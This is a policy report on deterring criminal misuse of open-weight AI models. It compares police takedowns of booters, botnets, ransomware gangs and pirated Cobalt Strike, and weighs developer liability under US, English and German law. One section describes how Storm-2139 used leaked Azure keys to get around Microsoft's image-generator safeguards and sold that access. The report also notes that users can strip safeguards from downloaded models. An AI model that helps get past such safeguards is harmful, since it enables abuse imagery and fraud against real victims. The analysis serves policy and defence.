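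A frequent offender's risk of arrest can be much higher than the arrest rate per crime. Suppose each attack has an independent 0.3% chance of leading to arrest. Someone who carries out 100 attacks then has about a 26% chance of being arrested at least once (1 − 0.997¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.26). That risk might well deter people if they thought about it. For an offender who never leaves a haven, the chance stays close to zero however many people he attacks.

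There is less research on cybercrime itself. In *Booting the Booters* (2019), Collier, Thomas and colleagues studied services that knock websites offline for a fee, and found that highly publicised court cases had no consistent effect on the number of attacks.

The Scattered Spider arrests may have worked better. The National Crime Agency says that the arrests of Jubair and Flowers effectively halted the group's activity, and that Microsoft's assessment supports this. But the agency has an interest in presenting its own operation as a success, and hackers using the group's name kept claiming attacks into early 2026, months after the arrests, according to SecurityWeek (2026). No new claims had appeared in the months before the sentencing.

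If the arrests did reduce attacks, they may have done so by removing the group's organisers rather than by deterring others. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, notes that security companies thought only two to four people were driving the group's attacks. Some of the main members had also grown old enough to arrest, since the FBI generally waits until suspects turn 18. Uren cites a specialist in juvenile cybercrime who says teenagers with little sense of the future are hard to deter.

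Arresting a few key people works best when their skills are scarce. Scattered Spider relied on a handful of members who were unusually good at deceiving company help desks. If downloaded models let less talented people do the same work, police would have to arrest many more people to get the same result.

### Which users of downloaded models can police reach?

Of the seven offenders or groups with a documented link to an open-weight model, only the two who made sexual abuse images are known to have faced charges. Both were charged in their own countries, so neither had to be extradited. Foreign police cannot arrest the man in Zhuhai or members of the Chinese state-affiliated groups unless they travel abroad.

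Offenders are easiest to bring to court when they live in the victim's country or in one that cooperates with it. Those who live in a haven but take holidays abroad run some risk of arrest, especially if they don't know about the charges. Carelessness by offenders in either group helps police find them. It is little help against someone who stays in a haven, because police may know his name and address and still be unable to arrest him.

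Open weights therefore hinder police most when a careful offender is in a cooperative country, because a name from a model company's records might have led to an arrest there. In the hospital case, such records would mostly have helped governments decide whom to sanction.

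## What do takedowns of criminal services achieve?

Police who can't arrest an offender can still disrupt the service he sells or relies on. They don't need his government's help if the servers or domain names are in a cooperative country. Many of the services they close come back within days or months, often with fewer customers. Takedowns do much less against someone who runs a downloaded model at home, because he may not rely on any service.

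### How a takedown works

Investigators first work out which servers, domain names and accounts keep the service running. Security companies do much of this mapping because they see the attacks on their customers. In 2025, for example, Trend Micro began giving German federal police information about a phishing service called Kratos, which the police shut down in July 2026. Investigators may also buy the service to check that it does what it advertises.

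Next, police need court orders. A domain name directs visitors to a particular server, and a company called a registrar controls which one. One American seizure order, published by the Justice Department, required the registrar Namecheap to point a set of domain names at FBI servers and block their transfer. Visitors then see a police notice, but the original server keeps running. Police can serve warrants on the company that hosts it or get internet providers to block its traffic, as the security news site teiss explains.

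Police can also redirect infected computers. In a botnet, a network of hijacked machines, the malware on each machine regularly contacts a control server for instructions. If police take over the address it contacts, the machines connect to the police instead, which is called sinkholing. The criminals lose control and the police learn which machines are infected, but the malware stays until someone removes it.

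Police sometimes infiltrate a service before they close it. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) describes how Dutch police secretly monitored the online black market Hansa while customers arrived from AlphaBay, a rival that had just been shut down. Seized records can also expose customers. Europol used a database from the SmokeLoader botnet to identify people who had paid to use it, according to ITPro's *Seized database helps Europol snare botnet customers in ‘Operation Endgame’ follow-up sting*.

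Many operations also include messages meant to frighten customers or make them distrust the seller. Police behind Operation Endgame, a long campaign against malware, publish short videos with Russian subtitles. One mocks the administrators of the DanaBot malware for infecting their own computers, according to Risky Business' *Law Enforcement Is Finally Making Progress on Ransomware*.

### Websites that sell attacks

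The most detailed evidence on takedowns concerns booters, websites that sell DDoS attacks, which flood a target with traffic until it drops offline. A subscription costs as little as a few dollars a month. Vu and colleagues studied an international action against booters that came in two waves. On 14 December 2022, the FBI seized 49 domain names belonging to 48 of the largest booters, about half of those then operating. On 5 May 2023, American authorities seized 13 more, belonging to 11 booters, nine of which had already lost a domain in December.

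The researchers hosted the police notice that replaced the seized sites, so they could log attempts to visit them. They recorded 2.7 million visits, nearly a third of them by bots. They used a web analytics company's estimates for traffic to the sites before the seizures and for traffic to replacement sites. To count attacks, they combined records from two networks of decoy machines, alerts from the security company Netscout and the totals that booters publish for their own attacks. They also studied 1,704 forum posts and more than 34,000 Telegram messages.

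Of the 48 booters in the first wave of takedowns, 25 came back, after a median of 19 hours. All 11 in the second wave came back, after a median of 42 hours. About three-quarters of the first-wave booters that returned used a domain name nearly identical to their old one.

Most customers didn't follow them. The replacement sites had 80–90% fewer visits than the originals. The second wave cut visits to the first set of replacements by another 70%, but that traffic recovered within two weeks. The number of attacks fell less than the number of visits:

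| Source of the weekly count | Before the first wave | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopscotch decoy machines | 45,000 | 25,000 | −44% |
| AmpPot decoy machines | 80,000 | 40,000 | −50% |
| Netscout alerts, for the type of attack booters usually sell | 100,000 | 70,000 | −30% |
| Booters' own totals | 55 million | 45 million | −18% |

Vu and colleagues put the overall fall in attacks at 20–40% and found that it lasted about six weeks at most. The second wave of takedowns had no statistically significant effect in any of the four datasets. The first result may overstate the effect of the takedowns, because attacks often dip around Christmas. The model allows for seasonal changes, but Vu and colleagues still treat their estimate as an upper limit.

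Attacks recovered although the seized sites didn't, so their customers probably went elsewhere or new customers replaced them. Two major booters, which accounted for more than half of all self-reported attacks, survived both waves, and small new ones opened. Operators may have started to avoid American companies. In the first wave, 88% of the seized domains were registered in the United States, compared with 69% of only 13 domains in the second.

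The action did have some lasting effects. Twenty-three booters never returned, and forum users became more worried about arrest and less likely to think booters were legal. Britain's National Crime Agency also set up fake booters that warned people who registered, but these attracted only about 7,000 visits and were mostly inactive after about a week.

An earlier British campaign had done better for a few thousand pounds. From December 2017 to June 2018, the agency bought Google adverts warning people who searched for such attacks that they were illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing for those six months while attacks on other countries kept rising, but the effect vanished soon after the adverts ended.

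Authorities have repeatedly acted against DDoS-for-hire services, known as booters. They seized 27 booters in December 2024 and nine more domains in May 2025, when Polish police also arrested four administrators, according to Legal Newsline's *Justice Department seizes nine domains linked to DDoS-for-hire operations* (2025).

### Botnets

Edwards and colleagues studied botnet takedowns by modelling how much spam came from different internet providers' networks before and after them. Here too, most takedowns had little effect after about six weeks, but those that included seizures worked best in the long run, according to the summary in *Marked for Disruption* (Ife, Shen and colleagues, 2021). The seizures may not be the whole reason, since police probably seize equipment most often where local authorities are helpful and the evidence is good.

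Ife and colleagues used a year of download records from 12 million users of Symantec's security software to follow Dridex, Dorkbot and Upatre, three malware operations that police acted against in late 2015. The operations partly moved their activity elsewhere and partly carried on as before. If a takedown is incomplete and the operators stay free, they can also rebuild in a form that is harder to disrupt.

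### Operation Endgame

Operation Endgame began in May 2024 and targets the malware that gives ransomware gangs their first access to a victim's network. Its first round hit five such programs, including Bumblebee and SystemBC, according to Spamhaus' *Operation Endgame*. Bumblebee was in use again about four months later, according to heise online's *After Operation Endgame*. Police targeted it again in May 2025, in a round that also hit DanaBot. DanaBot returned with a new version after six months, according to Paganini's *New Danabot Windows version appears in the threat landscape after May disruption* (2025).

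SystemBC, which turns infected machines into relays for criminals' traffic, kept operating despite a law enforcement takedown, according to SecurityWeek's *SystemBC Infects 10,000 Devices After Defying Law Enforcement Takedown*. The security company Silent Push found more than 10,000 infected addresses and saw the developer still posting updates on a Russian-language forum. Many of the control servers were hosted by companies that tolerate abuse, so asking them to switch the servers off would probably achieve little.

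The police have responded by repeating the operation. In May 2025 they took down about 300 servers and 650 domains, partly to hit successors to the malware from the first round, according to Albanian Daily News' *Operation ENDGAME Strikes Again*. Eurojust's *Operation Endgame continues* (2026) records that they disabled another 326 servers in June 2026. They disabled 235 more in November, including 102 used by StealC, a password-stealing program they had already hit in June. These totals don't measure how many attacks the police prevented.

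Some of the benefits last even if the malware returns. *International operation dismantles malware networks, exposes 6.4 million stolen credentials* (Otto, 2026) reports that in November police recovered stolen login details belonging to 6.4 million victims and cleaned 681 hacked websites. Police are passing the login details to services such as Have I Been Pwned so that people can check whether they are affected and change their passwords.

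### LockBit

Operation Cronos aimed to ruin the reputation of the ransomware group LockBit as well as seize its servers. In February 2024, the National Crime Agency and its partners took control of the group's internal systems and public website. Crooke (2025) recounts in *Crackdowns and takedowns* that visitors to the site found a notice saying it was under police control. Affiliates who logged in saw a message that the police had their details. The agency also announced that LockBit had kept data from some victims who had paid, which gave future victims less reason to pay for a promise to delete theirs.

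The ransomware gang LockBit resurfaced within a week of the operation against it. But Britain's National Crime Agency said in May 2024 that the number of active affiliates had dropped from 194 to 69 and that LockBit's average monthly attacks in Britain had fallen by 73%. These are the agency's figures about its own operation, and some affiliates had moved to other gangs or begun working alone. A year after the operation, a British official told Computer Weekly that ransomware had "plateaued, but not decreased".

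Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, estimated in early 2025 that ransom payments had fallen 35% in 2024, to about $814 million. It is hard to credit Cronos with the whole decline, because payments in the first half of 2024 were slightly higher than a year earlier and fell only in the second half. By then another large gang, ALPHV, had also collapsed, and victims in general had become less willing to pay.

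In *Assessing the Impact of Ransomware Interventions and Countermeasures*, Smeets, MacColl and colleagues distinguish a takedown's effect on the targeted gang from its effect on ransomware as a whole. Operation Cronos clearly hurt LockBit, whose income fell by about 79% in the second half of 2024, according to Chainalysis. It probably also contributed to the wider decline in ransomware, but nobody can say how much.

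### Kratos and QScan

Kratos rented out software for stealing Microsoft 365 logins and had more than 1,800 subscribers. On 20 July 2026, German and American authorities shut down over 200 of its servers, and Indonesian police arrested its developer. The arrest may make Kratos harder to rebuild. Tycoon 2FA, a similar service, survived the seizure of 330 domains in March, according to CrowdStrike's *Tycoon2FA Phishing-as-a-Service Platform Persists Following Takedown*. But Kratos grew out of an older kit called Sneaky2FA, and someone else may build a new kit from Kratos.

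In August 2026, the American government disabled the Chinese contractors' hacking tools by seizing domain names written into their code. QScan searched for vulnerable devices and took some of them over, and QTRouter sent attackers' traffic through those devices. Both programs stopped working because they depended on the seized names, according to eSecurity Planet's *FBI Seizes Domains Behind China-Linked Hacking Operation* (2026). Nobody has been charged, and a researcher who tracked the group expects it to build new infrastructure.

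Police can't stop a downloaded model from working by seizing a domain name, because the model can run on a computer with no internet connection.

### What police can seize when criminals use AI

Police can use these methods against businesses that sell AI misuse. A criminal chatbot has a website, a way of taking payments and usually a list of subscribers. ThreatDown found that many of these chatbots are built on mainstream companies' models, so those companies can also cut the sellers off. If a seller runs downloaded weights instead, he loses his server and perhaps his customers in a takedown, but he can load another copy of the model onto a new server within hours.

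"Nudify" sites, which turn photographs of clothed people into fake nudes, are vulnerable in similar ways. In August 2024, San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 such sites, which had received more than 200 million visits in six months. By June 2025, ten were offline or no longer accessible in California, and one company had agreed to pay $100,000. If a site blocks only users in California, people elsewhere can still use it to make fake nudes of Californians, because they need only a photograph.

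Nudify sites also rely on ordinary technology companies. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, found in 2025 that Amazon or Cloudflare provided services to 62 of the 85 sites it examined. Such companies can drop a customer without waiting for a court, but the site may find a less scrupulous supplier, and people who make the same images with a model on their own computers don't need one.

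Takedowns also target rented servers. Apostol reports that RedVDS rented out virtual computers, and that in one month more than 2,600 of them sent about a million phishing messages a day to Microsoft's customers. Microsoft brought civil cases in the United States and Britain and worked with Europol and German authorities, who seized two domains and a server in Germany. In October 2026, the FBI seized the domain of Virtualine, a hosting company whose customers allegedly advertised sexual images of children and published intimate images without consent, according to *FBI Seizes Virtualine Domain Over Alleged Criminal Hosting and Bitcoin Money Laundering* (The Hacker News, 2026).

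Seizures like these could also disrupt offenders who rent computers to run large open-weight models. Police who seize the rented machine may recover prompts from it, but if they seize only the hosting company's domain name, its customers' machines may keep running.

### Microsoft's case against Storm-2139

Storm-2139 depended on access to Microsoft's servers, which gave the company several ways to stop it. The group gathered access keys that Microsoft's customers had accidentally exposed online. It used them to reach image generators on Microsoft's Azure service, got around the safeguards and sold access. Many buyers made sexual images of celebrities.

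In December 2024, Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia. The lawsuit allowed it to seize a website central to the business. When the court papers became public in January, members began blaming one another, and some wrote to Microsoft's lawyers to accuse others. In February 2025, Microsoft named four alleged members, who lived in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

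| What Microsoft could use | Effect on Storm-2139 | With downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|
| Records of requests | Helped Microsoft find the misuse | The developer would have none |
| Cancelling access | Cut the group off from the models | There would be no access to cancel |
| Better safeguards | Made the same trick harder to repeat | Existing copies wouldn't change |
| A claim for unauthorised access | Let Microsoft sue as a victim | Nobody would have broken into the developer's systems |
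| Seizing the website | Disrupted sales and provided evidence | Still possible |
| Naming members | Put pressure on the group | Still possible if someone identified them |

If the group had used downloaded weights, Microsoft would have lost the first four. Probably only a prosecutor or one of the people in the pictures could still have had the website seized. The seizure would also have done less damage, because the group would still have had a working model. If the buyers had run the model themselves, there might have been no website to seize.

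### How much misuse depends on a service

Takedowns shut down services, not model files, so their value depends on how many offenders need a service. Of the seven offenders or groups with a documented link to an open-weight model, at least three relied on a service. The Danish seller had a subscription website, and the LAMEHUG attackers and the man in Zhuhai used hosted models. Anderegg allegedly needed no service, and it is unknown whether the three groups TeamT5 reported on did. Between three and six of the seven (43–86%) therefore relied on a service.

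Only the Danish seller's website was a criminal service of the kind police usually take down. In the other two cases, Hugging Face or DeepSeek would have had to cut the user off. Even closing the Danish website would have stopped only the sales, because the seller made the images on his own computer.

The range is probably too high for misuse of open-weight models in general, since offenders who use no service are the least likely to be discovered. A reasonable guess is that more than half of all criminal use of AI currently depends on a service that somebody could close. Stolen access to hosted models is cheap, and most of the offers Halcyon found in criminal markets were for hosted services. But nobody has measured how much criminal use happens in private, and the true share could be well below half.

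Takedowns may also reduce that share by giving customers a reason to run models themselves. Vu and colleagues argue that leaving only skilled people able to carry out DDoS attacks would be a success, and booter customers seem to be mostly unskilled. Fewer than 3% of visits to the seized sites came through a public proxy or VPN, which are basic tools for hiding one's address. But running a small model takes much less skill than building an attack network. A nudify customer who loses his usual site can install a free program and download an image model that someone else has already modified.

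## What happened when other crime tools were copied freely?

Police dealt with crime tools that anyone could copy long before open-weight models existed. In the best-documented cases, they caught some of the people who wrote or used the tools but never got rid of the copies. The authorities and their private partners did best against Cobalt Strike, a lawful security program that criminals pirated. Its owner could go to court over the pirated copies, and the servers running them were visible from the internet. With a downloaded AI model, the owner usually can't go to court over the copies, and the computers running them usually aren't visible from the internet.

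### Mirai

Mirai is malware that takes over internet-connected devices such as cameras and home routers and uses them for DDoS attacks. Three young men in the United States, Paras Jha, Josiah White and Dalton Norman, built it in the summer and autumn of 2016. According to the US Justice Department, their botnet had hundreds of thousands of devices at its peak. That autumn Jha posted the source code on a criminal forum, so anyone could run Mirai or write a new version.

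Jha did this partly to protect himself. According to court documents quoted by Vice, he wanted "to create plausible deniability" in case police found the code on his computers. If many people had the code, having it would no longer suggest he had written it. The plan failed, and all three men pleaded guilty in December 2017. The US Justice Department said the men later helped the FBI with other complex cybercrime investigations.

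Other people had been using Mirai for more than a year by the time the three men who created it pleaded guilty. In October 2016, an attack with Mirai knocked Twitter and Netflix offline. Prosecutors didn't think the three men were responsible for it, because one of them, Jha, had already posted the code, according to WHYY's *Former Rutgers student, Pa. man plead guilty to creating web-crashing ‘botnet’*.

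The convictions had no effect on the copies. The security company Pulsedive has since counted 116 branches of Mirai among more than 21,000 samples, according to Hackread's *Mirai Malware Evolves into Hundreds of Variants Driving Botnet Growth*. One branch, Satori, infected over 260,000 routers. Two recent branches, Aisuru and KimWolf, have been linked to some of the largest DDoS attacks recorded.

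Police are still arresting people over these variants. In March 2026, American, Canadian and German authorities took down the infrastructure of Aisuru, KimWolf and two other botnets, which together had infected more than 3 million devices (Tsvetkova, 2026, *US says it disrupted botnets that infected over 3 million devices worldwide*). In May, Canadian police arrested a 23-year-old man in Ottawa on suspicion of building and running KimWolf (KrebsOnSecurity, 2026). He faces charges in Canada and the United States.

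The takedown may have helped. Spamhaus' *Botnet Threat Update Jan* (2026) counted 594 servers controlling Aisuru in the first half of 2026, down 42% from the previous six months. But the count for all botnets fell 30% over the same period, so Aisuru might have shrunk anyway. Spamhaus also found 254 servers that it still lists under the name Mirai, nearly ten years after Jha's post.

### Babuk and LockBit

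In September 2021, a member of the Babuk ransomware gang leaked its source code. SentinelOne's *Hypervisor Ransomware* identified ten ransomware families that had used the code to attack VMware ESXi, software that companies use to run many virtual computers on one machine. An attacker who locks that machine can disable all of them at once. The ten families appeared between mid-2022 and mid-2023, so the worst effects of the leak may have taken about a year to arrive.

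Some of those attackers might have found another tool if Babuk's code hadn't leaked. But SentinelOne thinks the leak gave people a working program for Linux systems that they might not have been able to write themselves. The count covers only attacks on this one kind of software, so it probably misses other uses of the code.

The leak of Babuk's ransomware code also helped victims, because it let researchers release a free decryption tool about two months later, according to SecurityWeek's *Leaked Babuk Code Fuels New Wave of VMware ESXi Ransomware*. Enforcement achieved less. In 2023, American prosecutors charged Mikhail Matveev, a Russian, over attacks that included a Babuk attack on the Washington, D.C., police department, but that attack happened before the leak.

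The ransomware code leaked from LockBit a year later took even less skill to use, because it was the builder for LockBit 3.0, a program that turns a few chosen settings into finished ransomware. Rapid7 (2025) reports that a Twitter user posted it on 21 September 2022, and Trend Micro traces the leak to a developer associated with the gang.

Soon afterwards, Kaspersky investigated an attack that used a version of LockBit 3.0. The ransom note came from a previously unknown group, the National Hazard Agency, which told the victim to negotiate by email or a messaging service instead of on LockBit's platform. Kaspersky later examined 396 LockBit samples and found that 312 (79%) were made with the leaked builders, according to Security Affairs. Each sample is a single file, so the 79% is not a share of attacks or victims.

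The leak also weakened the gang's control over who got attacked. LockBit forbade attacks on companies in Russia and some other former Soviet states, but its competitors apparently used the builder against those companies. LockBit's operators had to explain on the dark web that they weren't responsible, according to Kaspersky. A gang in a safe haven can keep the government tolerant by sparing local victims, but it can't impose that rule on strangers who have a copy of its tools. The same is true of downloaded models, and a safe haven whose own citizens become victims might have more reason to make arrests.

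Operation Cronos seized LockBit's servers in February 2024 but could not remove the copies of its builder already in circulation. In 2025 Rapid7 examined ransomware that a group calling itself Babuk 2.0 was offering to its affiliates and found that it was LockBit 3.0 under another name.

Cisco Talos points out that this mixing of names makes attribution harder. Before the leak, a LockBit file on a victim's computer suggested that the attacker was one of the gang's affiliates. After the leak, the attacker could have been almost anyone, so investigators had to rely more on other evidence, such as the ransom note and the payment address. With an openly released model, investigators face this problem from the day of release.

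### Cobalt Strike

Cobalt Strike is a commercial program that lets security testers simulate attacks. It installs a small program called a beacon on a target computer. The beacon contacts a control server, from which the tester can explore the rest of the network. Criminals pirated older versions and used them in dozens of ransomware attacks on healthcare institutions, according to The Record's *Malicious use of Cobalt Strike down 80% after crackdown, Fortra says*. Microsoft has also found hackers working for Russia, China, Vietnam and Iran using pirated copies.

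In March 2023 Fortra, the company that owns Cobalt Strike, won an order from a federal court in New York together with Microsoft and Health-ISAC, a group through which healthcare organisations share security information. The order let them go after the criminals' control servers by notifying internet providers and national computer emergency teams, which then helped take the servers offline and cut their connection to infected machines. Microsoft's *Stopping cybercriminals from abusing security tools* (2023) explains that the company usually targets the servers behind one family of malware, but this time wanted to remove the pirated copies of Cobalt Strike themselves.

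Police joined the effort in the summer of 2024 through Operation Morpheus, which the British National Crime Agency led. They acted against 690 instances of malicious Cobalt Strike software at 129 internet providers in 27 countries. By the end of the week, 593 of them, or 86%, were offline.

Fortra announced in March 2025 that unauthorised copies of Cobalt Strike had fallen by 80% in two years, but it isn't clear what it had counted. ITPro's *Cobalt Strike abusers have been dealt a hammer blow* describes the figure as copies observed in the wild each day. Fortra's *Cobalt Strike Takedown Effort Cuts Cracked Versions by 80%* (2025) refers to copies "in circulation", a much bigger claim because it would include copies on private hard disks, which nobody can count. Neither ITPro nor The Record explains the method.

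If the figure is a daily count of running servers, it could fall by 80% even if criminals set up as many servers as before. Suppose they start ten a day and each one runs for five weeks, so 350 are running on any given day. If providers start removing each server after one week, that number falls to 70. Fortra did report an average of less than a week between detection and takedown in the United States, and less than two weeks worldwide. Quick removal is still useful because it gives each attacker less time inside a victim's network.

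Spamhaus, which tracks malicious servers, counts those it identifies in each half-year, so faster removal should affect its figures less. The table also shows its figures for Sliver, a free, open-source program with a similar purpose.

| Period | Cobalt Strike servers | Sliver servers |
|---|---|---|
| July–December 2023 | 5,628 | 800 |
| January–June 2024 | 3,348 | 665 |
| July–December 2024 | 3,737 | 495 |
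| January–June 2025 | 4,107 | 1,177 |
| July–December 2025 | 3,451 | 1,904 |
| January–June 2026 | 1,110 | 3,008 |

The 41% fall in early 2024 (Spamhaus, *Botnet Threat Update Jan*, 2024) came before Operation Morpheus's week of takedowns. In the six months after the takedowns, the number of Cobalt Strike servers rose by 12% (Spamhaus, *Botnet Threat Update Jul*, 2025). It rose by another 10% in the first half of 2025, leaving it only 27% lower than in late 2023 (Spamhaus, *Botnet Threat Update Jan*, 2025). Fortra's comparison starts earlier in 2023, so a drop before the first row of the table could explain some of the difference, but probably not all of it. Recorded Future's *2025 Year in Review* (2026) likewise found only a slight decline in 2025. Cobalt Strike still accounted for more than half of the control servers that the report linked to security tools of this kind.

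The big drop came in the first half of 2026, when Spamhaus's figure fell to 80% below its late-2023 level. Over the same six months, Sliver gained 1,104 servers, almost half as many as the 2,341 that Cobalt Strike lost. Spamhaus leaves open whether the cause was successful disruption, a change of tactics by attackers or both. Fortra had expected criminals to switch to other tools and move their servers to countries where they were harder to reach.

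The campaign might still have achieved something even if every new Sliver user had come from Cobalt Strike, because the two programs' combined server count fell 36%, from 6,428 in late 2023 to 4,118 in early 2026. Some attackers will have moved to other tools, though. Sliver is also harder to target through the courts, because its licence lets anyone copy it and so nobody can get an order against unlicensed copies.

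### How far model weights resemble these tools

In all these cases, as usual, police could catch an offender only if he happened to be within their reach and had left enough traces. They caught Mirai's authors in the United States and the alleged KimWolf operator in Canada. Efforts to suppress the tools worked mainly against servers and sites where the files were easy to get. Fortra, for example, had pirated copies removed from file-sharing sites and social media. Such removals probably deter some casual users, though nobody seems to have measured how many, and they don't affect people who already have a copy.

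Weights differ from these tools in several ways, a few of which help enforcement. The most useful difference is that large models need expensive hardware. Mirai can run on a cheap camera, but a model with 120 billion weights, stored at half a byte each, needs about 60 gigabytes of memory to hold them. Most laptops have much less, so an offender will often have to rent a machine from a company that police can find. This does not help with models small enough to run at home.

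Models also lose value as better ones appear. This matters most for hacking, because defenders can use a newer model to find and fix the flaws that an older one would have found. It matters much less for fraud and abuse images, where an old model may be good enough. The software that made the Danish seller's images in 2023 can make the same images today. If developers keep releasing better weights, offenders can also replace an ageing model with the next one. And old tools can stay useful for a long time, as Mirai and LockBit 3.0 have, even though security companies know both well.

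Enforcement is harder when a tool also has lawful uses. A hosting company that finds LockBit's builder on a customer's server has good reason to call the police, but it learns almost nothing from finding gpt-oss-120b, because so many people use that model for ordinary work. Jha had to publish his code to get an excuse for possessing it, whereas anyone with a popular open-weight model already has an excuse. Cobalt Strike is an intermediate case. It has many honest users, but they pay for a licence, so Fortra could treat an unlicensed copy as suspect. Some open-weight licences forbid criminal use, but an offender's copy is identical to everyone else's, so finding a copy doesn't show that anyone has broken the licence.

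Popular AI models also have lawful uses, so deleting every copy of one would mostly hurt people who had done nothing wrong, whereas hardly anyone would miss the Babuk ransomware. This is a good reason not to judge a release by how many copies survive.

A model in use is also much harder to detect. Malware has to reach the victim's computer, where security software can recognise it, and a botnet or a Cobalt Strike beacon has to contact a control server. That is how Spamhaus can count them and how Fortra knew where to send its notices. When a model writes a phishing email, the victim receives only the email. Sliver is probably the closest match to an open-weight model among these tools, since it is free, lawful to copy and useful to honest people. But its users have to run a server that somebody might find, while someone who runs a model at home does not.

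Finally, a model can serve many different crimes. Researchers with Babuk's code could build a decryption tool for its victims, and that one tool countered the program's whole purpose. No single tool does the same for a model that one person uses to write scam messages and another uses to look for flaws in hospital software, so defenders have to deal with each crime separately.

Jha used his own malware to attack people, so prosecutors could convict him without deciding whether publishing code is itself a crime. But companies that publish general-purpose models normally take no part in the offences, so any case against them would have to rest on the release. That is closer to the problem American prosecutors faced with the developers of Tornado Cash, a program for hiding where cryptocurrency came from.

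## Can developers, download sites or cloud providers be held liable?

Under most existing law, a developer who publishes a general-purpose model is unlikely to be liable for what a stranger abroad does with it. Someone who adapts a model for crime is much more likely to be liable, and so is a website that keeps offering such a model after learning its purpose. Courts have decided few cases about AI models, so much of the argument relies on older disputes over file-sharing programs, guns and the cryptocurrency software Tornado Cash.

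### Why the law turns to intermediaries

The hospital has little hope of recovering its losses from the man in the haven, and its government has little hope of punishing him. Both may therefore look for someone within reach who could have prevented the attack. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asked when the law should penalise people who neither commit a wrong nor mainly profit from it but might be able to stop it. His examples included accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud. As Zittrain (2006) recounts in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, Kraakman thought this kind of liability made sense under four conditions:

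- The misconduct is serious, and no practicable penalty deters the people who commit it.
- The gatekeepers don't already have enough reason of their own to prevent it.
- They can and will prevent it reliably, even if the offender tries to go elsewhere.
- Legal rules can get them to detect it at a reasonable cost.

Ransomware attacks from a safe haven are serious and very hard to deter. Even without liability, companies have some reason to prevent them, because no developer wants its model blamed for closing a hospital. But the developer doesn't pay for the hospital's losses. It is much less clear that any company could have stopped the man or even noticed him.

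| Company | Could it stop a determined offender? | Could it detect the misuse? |
|---|---|---|
| Company that hosts a model | It can cut him off, but he can switch to another model | Often, from its logs |
| Developer deciding whether to publish weights | It can keep that model from him, but he may find a similar one | No, because nobody has misused the model yet |
| Developer after publication | No | No |
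| Model hub | Only if he can't get the file elsewhere | It can see how a publisher describes a model, but not what people do with it |
| Cloud provider | It can close his account, but he can rent elsewhere or use a smaller model at home | Sometimes, from complaints, payments or unusual traffic |

Kraakman distinguished "chaperones", who watch a client over time, from "bouncers", who turn away obvious troublemakers. A company that runs a model for its users can act as a chaperone, while a download site can act only as a bouncer. A developer can do neither once it has published the weights.

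Zittrain saw a similar problem with file-sharing. In 2005 the US Supreme Court ruled against Grokster, whose program people used to copy music, but he pointed out that the ruling had no practical effect on the spread or use of such programs. He predicted that as central websites disappeared, pressure would move to software developers, who might have to write programs they could recall or change later. His prediction fits open weights badly because their developers can't recall them.

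### Complicity

Someone who helps another person commit a crime can be guilty of it too. The rules vary, but prosecutors normally have to prove that the helper knew about the crime and meant to assist it. The developer in the hospital case had never heard of the man or his plan, though it presumably knew that some of its millions of users would commit crimes.

The US Supreme Court has twice found that kind of general knowledge insufficient in civil cases. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), relatives of a man killed in an Islamic State attack in Istanbul sued social media companies for letting the group use their services. The court held that the companies hadn't aided the attack by offering everyone the same service and failing to remove terrorists. In 2025 it rejected Mexico's lawsuit accusing American gun makers of knowingly supplying dealers who sold to traffickers, because Mexico hadn't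 plausibly alleged that the makers took part in the illegal sales. That case resembles the misuse of open weights because companies made a lawful product in one country and criminals used it in another.

English law sets a lower bar in one respect. Under the Serious Crime Act 2007, a person commits an offence by doing something capable of assisting a crime while believing that the crime will happen and that their action will help. The Act also protects people who behaved reasonably. A developer who expects some users to commit fraud might seem to meet the terms of the offence, but would have a good argument that releasing a model with many ordinary uses was reasonable.

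A modifier who builds a model for the extortionist, knowing about the hospital, is a much easier target under either country's law.

### The German study

Mojica-Hanke, Goger and colleagues (2026) take the risk to developers more seriously in *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers*, a study of German law. They considered who commits a crime when a model generates child abuse images. Two computer scientists wrote the scenarios, which two Bavarian cybercrime prosecutors and two legal scholars analysed separately before resolving their disagreements.

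In the main scenario, a developer publishes a general-purpose image model, and a user in Germany downloads it and uses it to make realistic abuse images. The user is the main offender. The researcher, independent developer or company's legal representative responsible for the model may be guilty of aiding the user. The company itself can't be guilty, because German criminal law punishes only individuals.

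Carelessness isn't enough for this offence, so a prosecutor must prove intent. But someone who foresees that the model may help an offender and consciously accepts the risk can have the necessary intent. According to Mojica-Hanke and colleagues, several facts could help to show this:

- **Safeguards.** If a developer used the best available safeguards and they reduced the risk to a tolerable level, a charge of aiding is unlikely to succeed. Weak or missing safeguards suggest that the developer accepted the risk.
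- **Purpose.** If the developer advertises a model for nudity, this can help to prove intent. If the model's stated purpose is abuse imagery, the intent is clear.
- **Expertise.** An experienced developer will find it harder to claim that he trusted nobody to misuse the model.
- **Terms of use.** A ban on making abuse images doesn't protect the developer, and a prosecutor could use it as evidence that he foresaw the problem.

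If someone else modifies the model, liability shifts mainly to the last modifier, though the original developer may still be liable. Moving abroad may not prevent prosecution either, because German law lets prosecutors pursue offences involving child abuse material even when everyone involved is foreign and acted outside Germany.

The test for safeguards would be hard to meet. A downloadable model's safeguards have to be up to date when the user downloads it, which may be years after publication, so a researcher who published a model in 2023 would have to keep updating it or withdraw it. It is also unclear whether safeguards that users can remove could ever reduce the risk enough. A strict prosecutor might argue that they can't, which would make almost any capable image model risky to publish. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues advise developers to prefer hosted models.

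German courts haven't tested the study's legal interpretation, and the study identified no pending criminal case against an AI provider. It cites the CompuServe case as a warning. In 1998 a Munich court gave the head of the company's German subsidiary a two-year suspended sentence because customers had used the service to access child abuse material. A higher court overturned the conviction, but legislation didn't settle the legal position of German internet providers until 2007.

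The same reasoning would be harder to apply to the hospital attack. An image model can produce the whole illegal image, but the extortionist used a model to write some emails and code for a crime that also required a break-in, a ransom demand and a way to collect the money.

### Negligence and product liability

The hospital could sue the developer for negligence without proving that the developer meant to help anyone commit a crime. It would have to show that the developer owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and thereby caused the loss. Courts are often reluctant to hold one person liable for another's deliberate crime, though they sometimes do when the crime was foreseeable and the defendant had created the danger or had a duty to guard against it.

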